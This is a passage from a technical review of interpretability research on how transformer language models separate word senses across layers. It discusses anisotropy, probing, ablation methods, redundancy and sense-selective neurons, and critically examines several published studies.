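| Llama 2, with each sentence given twice | 68.1 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| BERT-large | 71.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The middle row gives results for the workaround of repeating the text and measuring the word at its second occurrence. This closed about 60% of the gap with BERT-large overall and all of it for nouns, but verbs remained well behind. Repetition could also help in other ways, since the second occurrence can attend to the first, so the later words may not account for the full 60%.

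Llama 2's best layer was the eleventh of 32 with a single copy and the eighth with two, whereas BERT-large's was the twenty-second of 24. Since repetition did not move Llama 2's peak to a later layer, its early peak is not simply the result of an incomplete context.

### Short and long contexts in BERT

Two studies of BERT-base measure the sublayers inside each layer separately, and the second also compares short contexts with longer ones. The first, *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?* (Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues, 2023), uses test sentences that all have the same form, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", with a polysemous word in second place and the cue to its sense after it. When two sentences used the word in different senses, the similarity between the word's vectors fell with depth to its lowest point at layer 9, then rose towards the top.

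Averaged over the layers, the similarity was 0.63 for the attention sublayer's vectors, 0.73 for the activations inside the MLP and 0.86 for the layer's final output. The paper concludes that attention contextualises the word most strongly. However, the layer's output includes the running total, which started from the same embedding in both sentences, so it would be more similar than attention's own contribution even if the MLP did most of the contextualising.

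*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) trained linear probes to identify a word's sense from the vectors of each sublayer in every layer. On the dataset of short sentences, the probes did best in the middle and upper layers. The second dataset has 34,879 samples from news and Wikipedia, with longer sentences and the word in any position, and accuracy on it was about the same at every layer and in every sublayer. On a subset of that dataset with one sentence for each sense, the probes did very badly throughout.

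The paper cautiously concludes that BERT's upper layers contextualise a word strongly when its position is fixed and the context is short, and that this does not systematically carry over to other positions and lengths. The caution is justified, but the experiment can't show that long contexts move the depth at which BERT separates senses. If a sense has only one sentence and a fifth of the sentences are held back for testing, the probe has never seen the senses it is tested on, unless different words share sense labels, so it was almost bound to fail on the subset. In the large dataset, as the paper acknowledges, some senses are much more common than others, and a probe that mostly learned to pick the common one would score the same at every layer.

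The short dataset is weak too, because it has only 58 sentences for 29 words, which leaves about twelve for a one-fifth test split. It also differs from the longer dataset in genre, vocabulary, word position and length, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of length. Testing that would require adding text around the same words and cues.

### Spanish nouns and human ratings

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, controlled the sentences much more tightly. They used 812 sentence pairs covering 102 nouns, and the sentences in each pair differ only in a short modifier. For example, "Compró el aceite de oliva" (she bought the olive oil) is paired with "de cocina" (cooking oil) for the same sense and "de motor" (motor oil) for a different sense. Spanish modifiers usually follow the noun, so the researchers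 could test only bidirectional models. They also asked 131 Spanish speakers to rate how related the two uses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs 2.11.

In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers, the cosine distance between the two uses was best at predicting whether they had the same sense at the sixth layer. It best predicted the human ratings at the twelfth layer, where it explained 36% of their variance, but it already explained 35% at the seventh, so the last five layers added almost nothing. Knowing whether the sense was the same explained 61% of the variance, far more than the distance did at any layer. Compared with the human ratings, BETO made different senses look too related and same senses not related enough. One explanation the researchers offer is that the input embedding mixes all of a word's meanings and continues to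 influence later layers. That would support part of the first view, but they did not test it.

The researchers then compared 12 models. In the BERT and RoBERTa families, the match with human ratings rose and then levelled off, while in the ALBERT family it rose and then fell in the last layers. The differences between families were weaker in a follow-up with English models. But Loureiro and colleagues, using a classifier instead of human ratings, also found a steep fall in the late layers of ALBERT in English, so this difference between families is probably real.

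Even a small change of context affected the results in the same study. The models' distances matched the human ratings better when each sentence ended with a full stop, although the stop gives no information about which sense of "aceite" is meant. The RoBERTa models were particularly sensitive to it.

### How a few dimensions can move the peak

Anisotropy means that vectors bunch together in a few directions instead of spreading evenly through the space, so two unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. The same can happen to two senses of one word. Suppose one sense of "bank" is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), so the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. Adding a third number that is 3 for every word gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The difference between the senses hasn't changed, but the cosine is now 0.9 and the angle is 26 degrees. If the shared number grows to 10 in the next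 layer, the angle falls to 8 degrees, and the senses seem to be merging even though only the shared number has changed.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine between random pairs of tokens into the contributions of each dimension. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions, which the paper calls "rogue dimensions", supply about 97% of the average similarity. In BERT's eleventh layer, after a single dimension is removed, the old similarities explain only about 5% of the variation in the new ones. The effect is much weaker in the lower layers. Standardising the vectors, by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, made cosine similarity agree better with human judgments of word similarity, and this agreement no longer dropped in the upper layers. The paper measured the distortion on random tokens rather than on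 two senses of one word, so its size for a word like "bank" is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues show that the distortion can change which layer performs best. Llama 2's best layer on the Word-in-Context test was the sixth with raw cosine and the eleventh with standardised vectors. Accuracy also rose with standardisation in every setting they tried.

The distortion also varies with depth and with the type of model. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measured anisotropy as the share of all variation that lies along the single strongest direction:

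anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of vectors after subtracting the average vector from each, and σ₁² is proportional to the variance along the corresponding direction. This direction's share of the total variance is highest in the middle layers of left-to-right models and roughly even across the layers of bidirectional models.

Scott and colleagues use this finding to defend their own middle-layer peak. They argue that anisotropy should make everything look closer together in those layers, so raw cosine if anything understates the peak. The argument has a gap because Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the average vector first, and raw cosine does not. For raw cosine, the relevant quantity is the average similarity of random tokens, which Timkey and van Schijndel found was highest in GPT-2's last two layers, at 0.64 and 0.89. Those layers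 are among those where Scott and colleagues saw the two senses move back together. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) likewise reports a strong contraction in the final layer of left-to-right models. Some of the late convergence could therefore come from the measure.

The D-score does not solve this problem, although Ma and colleagues present the baseline as an adjustment for anisotropy. Rearranging the formula shows why:

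D-score = (same-sense similarity − cross-sense similarity) − (same-sense baseline − cross-sense baseline)

A large shared dimension raises both baselines by about the same amount, so it nearly disappears from the second bracket, but it still narrows the angles in the first. The baselines correct for topic, as in the "bank" example, where they took two degrees off the score. But a layer or model with stronger rogue dimensions will still tend to have a lower D-score, however well it separates the senses. This may partly explain why RoBERTa-large scores 13.04 and BERT-large 20.81, even though Loureiro and colleagues found that both classify senses equally well, with an F1 of 75.

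Dividing by a distance helps. The silhouette coefficient, which Marques and colleagues use in their toolkit, takes the average distance a from an occurrence to others in its own group and the average distance b to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With distances a = 0.15 and b = 0.40, s is about 0.63. If a shared dimension shrinks both distances tenfold, the difference b − a falls from 0.25 to 0.025, but s stays at 0.63. Their manual describes the method but reports no results, and it groups occurrences by the subject of the source article, such as banking or rivers, which is only a proxy for the sense.

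### Why a probe can succeed where similarity shows little

Cosine similarity takes every dimension into account, in proportion to its size, while a probe can learn to ignore most of them. For the vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), a classifier that subtracts the second number from the first gets +1 for one sense and −1 for the other, and the shared 10 has no effect. The cosine between the same vectors is 0.99. Coenen and colleagues found that 128 of BERT's 768 dimensions are enough to preserve its accuracy on word senses. This suggests that real sense information also occupies only part of the vector, where a probe can find it but a comparison of whole vectors may not.

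Timkey and van Schijndel give another reason not to take a small cosine distance as evidence that a model processes two senses alike. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each model's last four layers and measured how much its predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions. A difference between senses may therefore strongly affect a model's predictions while barely changing the cosine similarity.

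Probes therefore tend to place disambiguation earlier than distance scores do. A probe can detect a faint difference as soon as attention brings in the cue, but a distance score rises only once the difference accounts for a sizeable part of the vector. For "pack", a probe was almost perfect after BERT's first layer, while the distances kept improving for several more layers. Marques and colleagues distinguish what a trained classifier can extract from what the model's own vectors already keep apart.

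Unlike a distance measure, a probe needs enough labelled examples of each sense. Without them it can reveal little, as Vijayakumar and colleagues' results on the longer sentences show.

### Which differences hold up

The clearest test of what the measure contributes is to hold the model fixed. In the table, "same or different" is the Word-in-Context test.

| Model | Measure | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
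| BERT-large, 24 layers | D-score, Ma and colleagues | 15th |
| | Same or different, standardised, Liu and colleagues | 22nd |
| | Same or different, raw cosine, Liu and colleagues | 23rd |
| | Nearest-average classifier, Loureiro and colleagues | 23rd |
| Llama 2, 32 layers | Same or different, raw cosine, Liu and colleagues | 6th |
| | Same or different, standardised, Liu and colleagues | 11th |
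| | Same or different, standardised, at the end of a prompt asking for the word's meaning, Liu and colleagues | 21st |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | Raw cosine distance, Scott and colleagues | 8th to 17th |
| | D-score, Ma and colleagues | 6th |

BERT-large's best layer varies by eight layers across the four measures, though the test sentences also vary and may explain some of the difference. Llama 2's best layer moves by five layers when only the standardisation changes. It is another ten layers higher when the prompt asks what the word means and the measurement is taken at the prompt's final colon, because the model has to carry the meaning to that position before it can answer. A claim that a model determines word senses at one particular layer can therefore be off by several layers, whatever the model.

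The order of the models is much more stable. Llama peaks in roughly the first third of its layers and BERT well beyond the halfway point, on both the D-score and the Word-in-Context test. Giving Llama 2 the whole sentence doesn't change this. For Llama-3.2-3B, the raw distances peak in the middle layers, but subtracting the distances obtained with reordered sentences, as in the previous section, moves the peak into the first seven layers, where the D-score also peaks.

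The advantage of homonyms that change part of speech appears in almost every model Ma and colleagues tested, in both languages, so it is unlikely to come from one model's geometry. GPT-2's peak is harder to locate. Its smallest version peaks at the ninth of 12 layers on the D-score and somewhere between the fifth and ninth on raw distance. These results are consistent, but none of these studies standardised GPT-2's vectors before looking for the peak, and rogue dimensions are strongest in its upper layers.

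## What is lost when embeddings, early attention or whole layers are removed

Layer-by-layer measurements show where two senses of a word differ, but the depth they identify depends on the measure, and they don't show whether the model needs what happens there. Ablation can test this by removing or damaging parts of the model. If the input embedding holds the senses, damaging it should hurt disambiguation more than damaging any other component. If the first few layers build them, removing early attention heads and MLPs should hurt most. If many layers each contribute a little, no single removal should matter much. But the same result would appear if two early heads could each separate the senses alone, because removing one would leave the other.

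### What goes in the gap

Every ablation replaces a component's output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Suppose one attention head writes (5, 1) at "lamb" after "marinated" and (5, −1) after "friendly". The second number depends on the cue word, while the first is 5 in every sentence.

Zero ablation replaces both outputs with (0, 0), which removes the 5 as well as the cue. If the later layers learned to work with a 5 in that position, their outputs will change for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "lamb". Zero ablation can therefore make a component look more important for word senses than it is.

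Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a large body of text, here (5, 0). This removes only what varies from sentence to sentence, which is usually the goal in a study of word senses. The average may be a vector that the head never produces for any sentence, so the later layers may receive slightly unusual input.

Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, chosen at random, and repeats this over many draws. Each replacement is a vector that the head actually produces. But a replacement from a sentence about a friendly dog removes the cue from "marinated" and also adds evidence for the wrong sense, so the measured damage includes both effects.

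When an experiment compares two contexts, giving both runs the same replacement for a head's output stops that head from contributing to the difference between them. If each run instead gets its own random draw, the draws may themselves make the two vectors at "lamb" differ, and could even increase the measured separation.

### Removing the embedding

A separation score can be misleading after an ablation. In the worked example at the start, the embedding of "lamb" was (3, 3), and the first layer added (1, 0) after "marinated" and (0, 1) after "friendly". The cosine distance between the two sums was 0.04. If the embedding is set to zero and the additions stay the same, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance rises to 1. By this measure the senses are 25 times further apart, even though the network has lost the information that the word is "lamb". In a real model the additions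 would change too, because the layers compute them from the embedding, so the outcome is hard to predict.

No published experiment appears to remove the input embedding, then each early attention layer in turn, and measure sense separation after each removal. It would be more useful to remove only part of the embedding. In the weighted-average picture, "bank" is (8, 2), where the 2 represents the river sense. A researcher could change the vector to (8, 0), leave every layer unchanged, and test whether the model gets worse at sentences about fishing but not at sentences about mortgages. If so, the later layers were relying on the river sense in the embedding. Otherwise, they were getting it from somewhere else, possibly the surrounding words or an early MLP that responds to the token "bank".

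The closest published design removes either the word or its context and looks at relations between words instead of senses. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 68,228 nouns in context from SemCor and trained probes to recognise how two nouns from different sentences are related, for example that a robin is a kind of bird. They used ModernBERT-large and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, which process text in both directions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which processes it left to right.

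To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask token in the two bidirectional models. In Llama they used the vector at the token before the noun, which the model computes without seeing the noun. To remove the context, they changed the attention weights so that each position attended either only to itself or equally to all positions. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors. The table shows the results for "is a kind of" (hypernymy). The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus what a probe scores on random vectors.

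| Model | Score, nothing removed | Average loss without the word | Average loss without the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Llama depends more on the word, and the other two models depend more on the context. One passage in the paper's results section reverses this, but the abstract and the figures agree. The pattern is weak support for the first view in left-to-right models. When every position attends only to itself, the vector for "bank" is the same in all sentences, so it can't carry information about which sense is meant. If Llama loses only 0.06 on average from changes like this, the relation task probably doesn't depend much on choosing the right sense. A probe could do fairly well by learning what each noun usually means.

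The experiment also can't show which layers are responsible for an effect, because it disables attention throughout the network and the main results come from the final layer. Removing information didn't always lower the score. For longer chains, such as inferring that a robin is an animal because it is a bird, Llama scored 0.07 higher on average with its attention distorted.

### Why losing the first layer is so costly

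Deleting a whole layer from a transformer is simple because the residual stream can carry the vectors past it. The layer's a and m drop out of the running total, and every later layer works on what remains. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi (a family of small Microsoft models), ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the damaged models' predictions with those of the intact ones on a million tokens of text similar to the models' training data.

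Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers generally left a model with 72 to 95% of its original accuracy. Removing the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions, which spread out over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one wrong token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported an even sharper contrast, in which only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

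Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is less a normal layer than "an extension of the embedding". This explains the damage from deleting it more plausibly than the idea that the first layer disambiguates words. The argument is strongest for Pythia, whose first MLP receives only the current token, so its output m₁ for "lamb" is the same in every sentence. The embedding plus m₁ is in effect a bigger lookup table. Later layers were trained on that sum, so when deleting the first layer removes m₁, they receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

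In Pythia, m₁ contains no information that distinguishes "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb", so a large part of the damage could come from losing information that has no bearing on which sense is meant. The first layer's attention output can carry the cue, but deleting the layer removes both outputs, so the result doesn't show how much damage comes from losing each. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention and can already respond to the cue, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

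When the first layer is removed, heads in the second layer can still attend to neighbouring tokens, so Lad and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that the rest of the network is blind to the immediate context. Those heads would be comparing damaged vectors, though, and may well attend to the wrong places.

There is a further reason not to tie the first layer's importance to words. The 2023 tuned lens experiment repeated an earlier one on ResNets, image-recognition networks that also keep a running total across layers. The first layer was exceptionally important in ResNets too, although they have no word senses to resolve.

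The mild average effect of deleting a later layer can also hide a large effect on a few tokens. These scores are averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens depend on choosing between two senses. Suppose one token in a hundred needs a certain layer, and that deleting the layer makes the correct prediction ten times less likely for that token and changes nothing else. The average log loss rises by ln(10)/100, or 0.023, and perplexity by about 2%. The layer would look almost useless, even though the model now does much worse on the tokens that matter for studying word senses. Detokenization gives a real example of a loss that appears only on the relevant words. When Busigin and Pinter deleted the second layer's MLP output at the last fragment of split words in Llama 2, the model recovered those words noticeably less well.

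Swapping layers is more informative about the gradual view than deleting them. If each layer refined the previous layer's output, running two layers in the wrong order should do about as much damage as deleting one. Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, which suggests that some of the operations can run in either order. A gradual build-up of word senses in these models would then look more like several layers adding partly independent pieces than like each layer refining the output of the one before.

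From these results and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages that they expect in all such models. The first is detokenization, when heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. They found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens is highest in the early layers. In the second stage, layers build up features of the text without yet making much progress towards a prediction. In the third, layers turn those features into candidate next words, and in the fourth they sharpen the choice. A cue like "marinated" could reach "lamb" in either of the first two stages. The deletions can't show which, because they were scored on general text and on benchmarks such as HellaSwag and LAMBADA, not on ambiguous words.

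### Heads that attend to the cue

Rivière and Trott's ablation experiment is the most directly relevant to word senses. It follows individual attention heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. As in the Spanish study, people had rated how related the two uses of each noun are. The measure at each layer is R², the share of the variation in those ratings explained by the cosine distance between the model's vectors for the two uses.

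Pythia-14M matches human judgments best at the third of its six layers, with an R² of 0.15. Pythia-410M, which uses rotary position encoding, assembles split words by about its fourth layer but matches human judgments best at the last of its 24 layers, with an R² of 0.52. The largest models reach at most 0.60, against 0.64 for agreement between people. Pythia-410M may still separate the senses earlier than its last layer, since BETO also matched human ratings best several layers above the one where it separated senses best.

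Copies of the Pythia models saved during training are public, which let Rivière and Trott see when the ability appears. In Pythia-14M, R² rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 and was then close to its final value, about 1.4% of the way through training. Over the same steps, the first and second heads of the third layer, labeled (3,1) and (3,2), began to attend from the ambiguous noun to the cue. Head (3,2) is the one from the "lamb" example at the start. Across both models, changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in R² during training.

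But a small model changes a lot between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Rivière and Trott also tested whether Pythia-14M prefers "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". That preference jumped at about the same steps and tracked disambiguation closely. The model may have been learning that adjectives go with the noun that follows them, and disambiguation may have improved as a result.

They then changed the sentences to see what the heads were responding to. In the original sentences the cue always comes right before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would look like a disambiguation head. When they inserted a few nearly meaningless words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,2) mostly attended to "of", while head (3,1) still attended to "friendly". Head (3,2) has some preference for cues, since it attended to them more strongly than to previous tokens in general, but its attention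 clearly depends heavily on position. Neither head worked well when the cue's part of speech changed. When the cue was a verb ("He polished the case" against "He filed the case"), or when a noun was the cue to an ambiguous verb ("The promise was broken"), other heads attended to the cue, most of them in the sixth layer, and the heads for verbs were different from those for nouns.

In Pythia-410M, by contrast, eleven heads attended to the cue more than to previous tokens in general. A few, such as the seventh and fourteenth heads of the first layer, did so consistently, regardless of the cue's distance from the noun or its part of speech. Rivière and Trott combined five of these measurements into one score and picked the six highest-scoring heads, three in the first layer and one each in the second, fourth and sixth. Going by attention alone, this is good evidence that a larger model develops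 heads that attend to cues more generally, and that many of these heads are in early layers.

### What happened when those heads stopped attending

Rivière and Trott changed the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, but not the matrices that determine what it copies, so the heads still produced output. In the first version, they set both matrices to zero. Apart from any constant terms, every comparison between positions then gives the same result, so the head spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens up to and including the noun. In "She liked the marinated lamb", if each word is one token, the cue "marinated" still gets a weight of 0.2. The head therefore still contributes an average that contains some of the cue. In the second version, they restored the matrices to their values after one step of training, when the head had barely learned anything.

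As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers that attended less to the cue. Each loss in the table is the loss for the chosen heads minus the loss for the control heads.

| | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in the model | 24 | 384 |
| Heads ablated | 2, separately and together | 6 |
| Where Rivière and Trott measured the loss | Best layer (3rd) | Average over all layers |
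| Extra loss of R², matrices set to zero | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Extra loss of R², matrices from step 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Extra loss at the best layer | As above | None detected |

In Pythia-14M the effect is fairly large. The model's R² drops by only 0.03, but it never gets much above 0.15. Relative to the intact model, disabling the chosen heads lowered R² by about 21 percentage points more than disabling the controls did. With the untrained matrices, the difference was 33 points. Disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training and disabling (3,2) did more harm later, a pattern that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

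In Pythia-410M the effect was about thirty times smaller and was strongest in the first twelve layers. In the final layers, disabling the six heads was no worse than disabling the controls, except at training step 1,000.

This result is awkward for the second view. The heads that attend most reliably to the cue are early, as the view predicts, but the model's best layer does just as well without them. Either these heads matter little or the cue has many routes to the noun. The second explanation seems more likely to me on the paper's own evidence, since some heads in the 23rd and 24th layers also attend to the cue, and Rivière and Trott left those intact. A late head can attend to "marinated" directly, whatever happened in the first layer.

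In both models, Rivière and Trott ablated heads only on the original sentences, where the cue comes right before the noun. They therefore did not test whether the models need the heads that coped with moved cues when the cue is elsewhere. They also leave open whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words. A head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may also link "marinated" to "pork", where there is no sense to choose. If so, the head attaches modifiers to nouns in general, and disambiguation relies on it.

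Retraining the same small model from a different random start can also change which layer attends most to the cue. Nine versions of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data, all improved at around the same training steps. The head that attended most to the cue was in the third layer in about half of them and in the fourth in the rest.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A small loss after an ablation can mean that the component did little, or that something else compensated for its removal, which can happen in two ways.

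With redundancy, several components supply the same information even before anything is removed. Suppose two heads each bring "marinated" to "lamb", and a later MLP needs only one of them. Removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both deprives the MLP of the information, so a researcher who tests one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Rivière and Trott think this kind of overlap explains their result in Pythia-410M, and other work also points to redundancy. Lad and colleagues cite a finding that about 70% of attention heads and 20% of feed-forward networks can be removed with minimal effect on task performance. In an informal 2025 update that it presented as preliminary, Anthropic's interpretability team reported significant evidence of "attention superposition", in which a single attention behaviour is spread over several heads. It also found such behaviours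 spread across layers. Removing any one head is therefore a poor test of such a behaviour.

In self-repair, a later component changes what it does because an earlier one is missing. McGrath and colleagues named this the "hydra effect" in 2023, and Lad and colleagues cite it as a sign that models contain parallel paths to the same output. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the score for "stew" and a later head adds 1, but the later head adds 4 if the early one is gone. Removing the early head lowers the total only from 5 to 4, although it supplied most of the score. A researcher can expose this by holding the later head's output at 1 during the ablation, which makes the total fall to 1.

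Normalisation can make up for some of the loss from removing a head, without any later head or MLP. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), which has length 10 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Removing a head that contributed (0, 4) leaves (6, 4), which has length 7.2, so the second number becomes 0.55 after normalisation. It would have been 0.40 if the length had stayed at 10, so dividing by the smaller length makes up more than a third of the loss.

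If Pythia-410M's heads are redundant, or if later heads compensate only when the early ones fail, the early heads may well carry the cue in the intact model, and the second view remains viable. But if late heads normally read the cue again and add to the sense each time, the gradual view is closer to the truth. Removing six early heads can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could do so by running the attention-blocking test suggested for the patching experiment both below and above a chosen layer.

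### Zeroing one layer at a time in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

Scott and colleagues report much larger losses than the studies above in their third experiment on ambiguous words. They say they zeroed the "residual stream activations" of one layer and then measured how much the difference between the two contexts shrank, averaged over all later layers. A loss of 100% means the two contexts have become indistinguishable. The table gives the results for homonyms, and those for polysemes were very similar.

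| Loss after zeroing one layer (%) | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, cosine distance | About 100 | Steep fall from the 7th layer | 10 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, cosine distance | 100 | 99.9 | About 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, cosine distance | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, predictions (KL divergence) | 100 | 100 | 95 |

GPT-2 and Qwen appear to depend completely on each of their early layers. Llama appears to keep the two word senses apart whichever layer is removed, but it can no longer use the difference. Scott and colleagues conclude that the models reach the same result but depend on their layers in different ways, and they contrast this with the universal stages that Lad and colleagues propose. Scott and colleagues could not find an architectural reason why GPT-2 and Qwen behave alike, since Qwen's design is much closer to Llama's than to GPT-2's.

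Whether any of this is informative depends on what exactly they set to zero, which they don't specify. There are three candidates.

The deletion may have removed only what the layer adds, as in Lad and colleagues' experiments. But they also tested GPT-2 Small, and it still made most of the same predictions without a middle layer. It would be very odd if the same deletion erased every trace of the difference between two contexts.

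They may have zeroed the whole vector only at the ambiguous word. In that case, later heads could read the cue again and rebuild some of the difference, as in their patching experiment, so a loss of 100% would be hard to explain.

Or they may have zeroed the whole vector at every position, which erases the entire text, including the cue. Both runs then continue from the same blank state, so the later layers compute the same thing in both. This guarantees a loss of 100% at any layer of any model, regardless of how the model handles word senses.

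The third reading would also explain why Llama differs from the other two models. GPT-2 has constant terms, or biases, in its sublayers, and Qwen2.5 has them in its attention. Given a blank input, both models still produce non-zero vectors, identical in the two contexts, so the cosine distance is 0 and the loss is 100%. Llama has no such terms, so its vectors stay at zero. Every next token then gets the same score in both contexts, so the KL divergence is 0 and its loss is 100%, as in the table. The cosine between two zero vectors, however, is undefined, so on this reading Llama's "robust" representations are an artefact of whatever number the software returns.

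The low figures for late layers don't fit, since blanking the text near the top should also cause a 100% drop. They would make more sense if the average included layers below the zeroed one, which the ablation can't affect, but Scott and colleagues describe an average over later layers only. None of the three readings accounts for the whole table. Until it is clear which is right, the contrast between the models is poor evidence about where any of them builds word senses.

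Another result points to the averaging. Scott and colleagues ran the experiment three times, protecting the first two, three or four layers from ablation, and in Llama the losses grew with the number of protected layers. If they zeroed only one layer at a time, protecting the third layer could not change the effect of zeroing the tenth, only which ablations went into the average.

Scott and colleagues always left at least the first two layers intact, to avoid disrupting the information coming from the embedding. So their experiments also leave out the layers where evidence for the second view is most needed. In those layers, attention can first carry information from "marinated" to "lamb", and Llama 2 does much of the joining of a word's fragments.

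## What a layer-level finding says about where a computation takes place

"The model separates the two senses of 'lamb' at its third layer" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. A toy example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose the vector at "lamb" in a twelve-layer model has only two numbers. The first identifies the word, and the second is positive for the meat and negative for the animal. After the second layer, the vector is (5, 0) in both sentences. The third layer adds (0, 3) after "marinated" and (0, −3) after "friendly", and no other layer changes the second number. At the end, the model makes "stew" more likely if the second number is positive.

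| Claim about a layer | Layers where it is true in the example | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vector there contains the sense | 3rd to 12th | Probes, distances between vectors |
| That layer wrote the sense | 3rd | Comparing the vector before and after the layer, swapping the layer's weights |
| The model later uses the sense in that vector | 3rd to 12th | Erasing the sense there and checking the prediction |
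| Changing the vector there changes the prediction | 1st to 12th | Adding something to the vector, editing weights |

A probe can find the sense at ten layers, although only the third layer computed it. An intervention works at all twelve, because the residual stream carries additions forward. Adding (0, −6) after the first layer makes the second number −6 + 3 = −3 in the "marinated" sentence. The model then treats the meat as an animal, although the first layer had no information about the sense. If the model's output step ignored the second number, the third layer would still have written the sense and later vectors would still contain it, but erasing or changing it would not affect the output.

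A word sense is built in the layer that adds it to a token's vector, but most of the layer-by-layer evidence shows only which vectors contain the sense.

### Neurons that respond to one sense

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for sense information in individual MLP neurons, as well as comparing whole patterns of activation through R_lex. For each neuron and each ambiguous word, they computed

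selectivity = |average activation for sense A − average activation for sense B| / standard deviation within a sense

If a neuron's activation averages 1.2 when "lamb" is meat and 0.2 when it is an animal, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its selectivity is 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if it scores above 2, and sense-blind if it scores below 0.5 and its activation is above the median, meaning it responds to the word but about equally to both senses.

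In GPT-2, between 0.72% and 0.88% of the neurons in each layer are sense-selective, so their number doesn't show which layer builds word senses. Some of them may appear selective only by chance, because the data have just 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If activations were normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons unaffected by word sense would score above 2 with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% would with ten.

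Probes trained on the sense-selective neurons identified the sense 91.1% of the time, against 41.9% for the sense-blind neurons and 68.9% for random ones. Ait Hou and Hwa apparently tested the probes on the same sentences they had used to choose the neurons, which exaggerates the gap between the first two figures. Choosing neurons that differ on those sentences raises the 91.1%, and choosing neurons that don't may explain why the sense-blind score is below the 50% expected from guessing. Each probe is trained on all the sentences but one and tested on that one. If a neuron's averages for the two senses are equal over all the sentences, leaving out a meat sentence with high activation lowers the remaining meat average, so the probe learns that high activation means the animal and mislabels the omitted sentence.

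The gap between the two groups' scores is much smaller in a second test, on Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns. Classifiers for GPT-2 scored 89.8% with the most selective quarter of the neurons, 88.3% with all of them and 83.6% with the sense-blind group. Always guessing a noun's more common sense would account for part of that 83.6%, but the sense-blind neurons may also carry sense information together that can't be detected in any one of them.

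To test whether the model uses the sense-selective neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the ambiguous word with their averages. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity.

| Neurons removed | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change on sense A sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
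| Change on sense B sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Reported gap | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing the neurons selective for sense B did much more damage to sense B than to sense A, which is good evidence that GPT-2 uses them. The result for sense A is weak, because removing its neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so a change of that size could be noise. The paper's headline result is that removing selective neurons is 6.6 times more specific than removing sense-blind ones, but that number averages the two selective groups and comes mostly from sense B.

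The contrast also shrinks in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing other neurons, but in models of 12 to 13 billion it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Because the researchers removed neurons from every layer at once, we can't tell from the table which layer matters.

### Labels on features

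Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They call these directions features and usually label each one from the texts where it is most active. If features corresponded to senses, a researcher could locate a sense by finding the first layer with a feature for "lamb, the meat".

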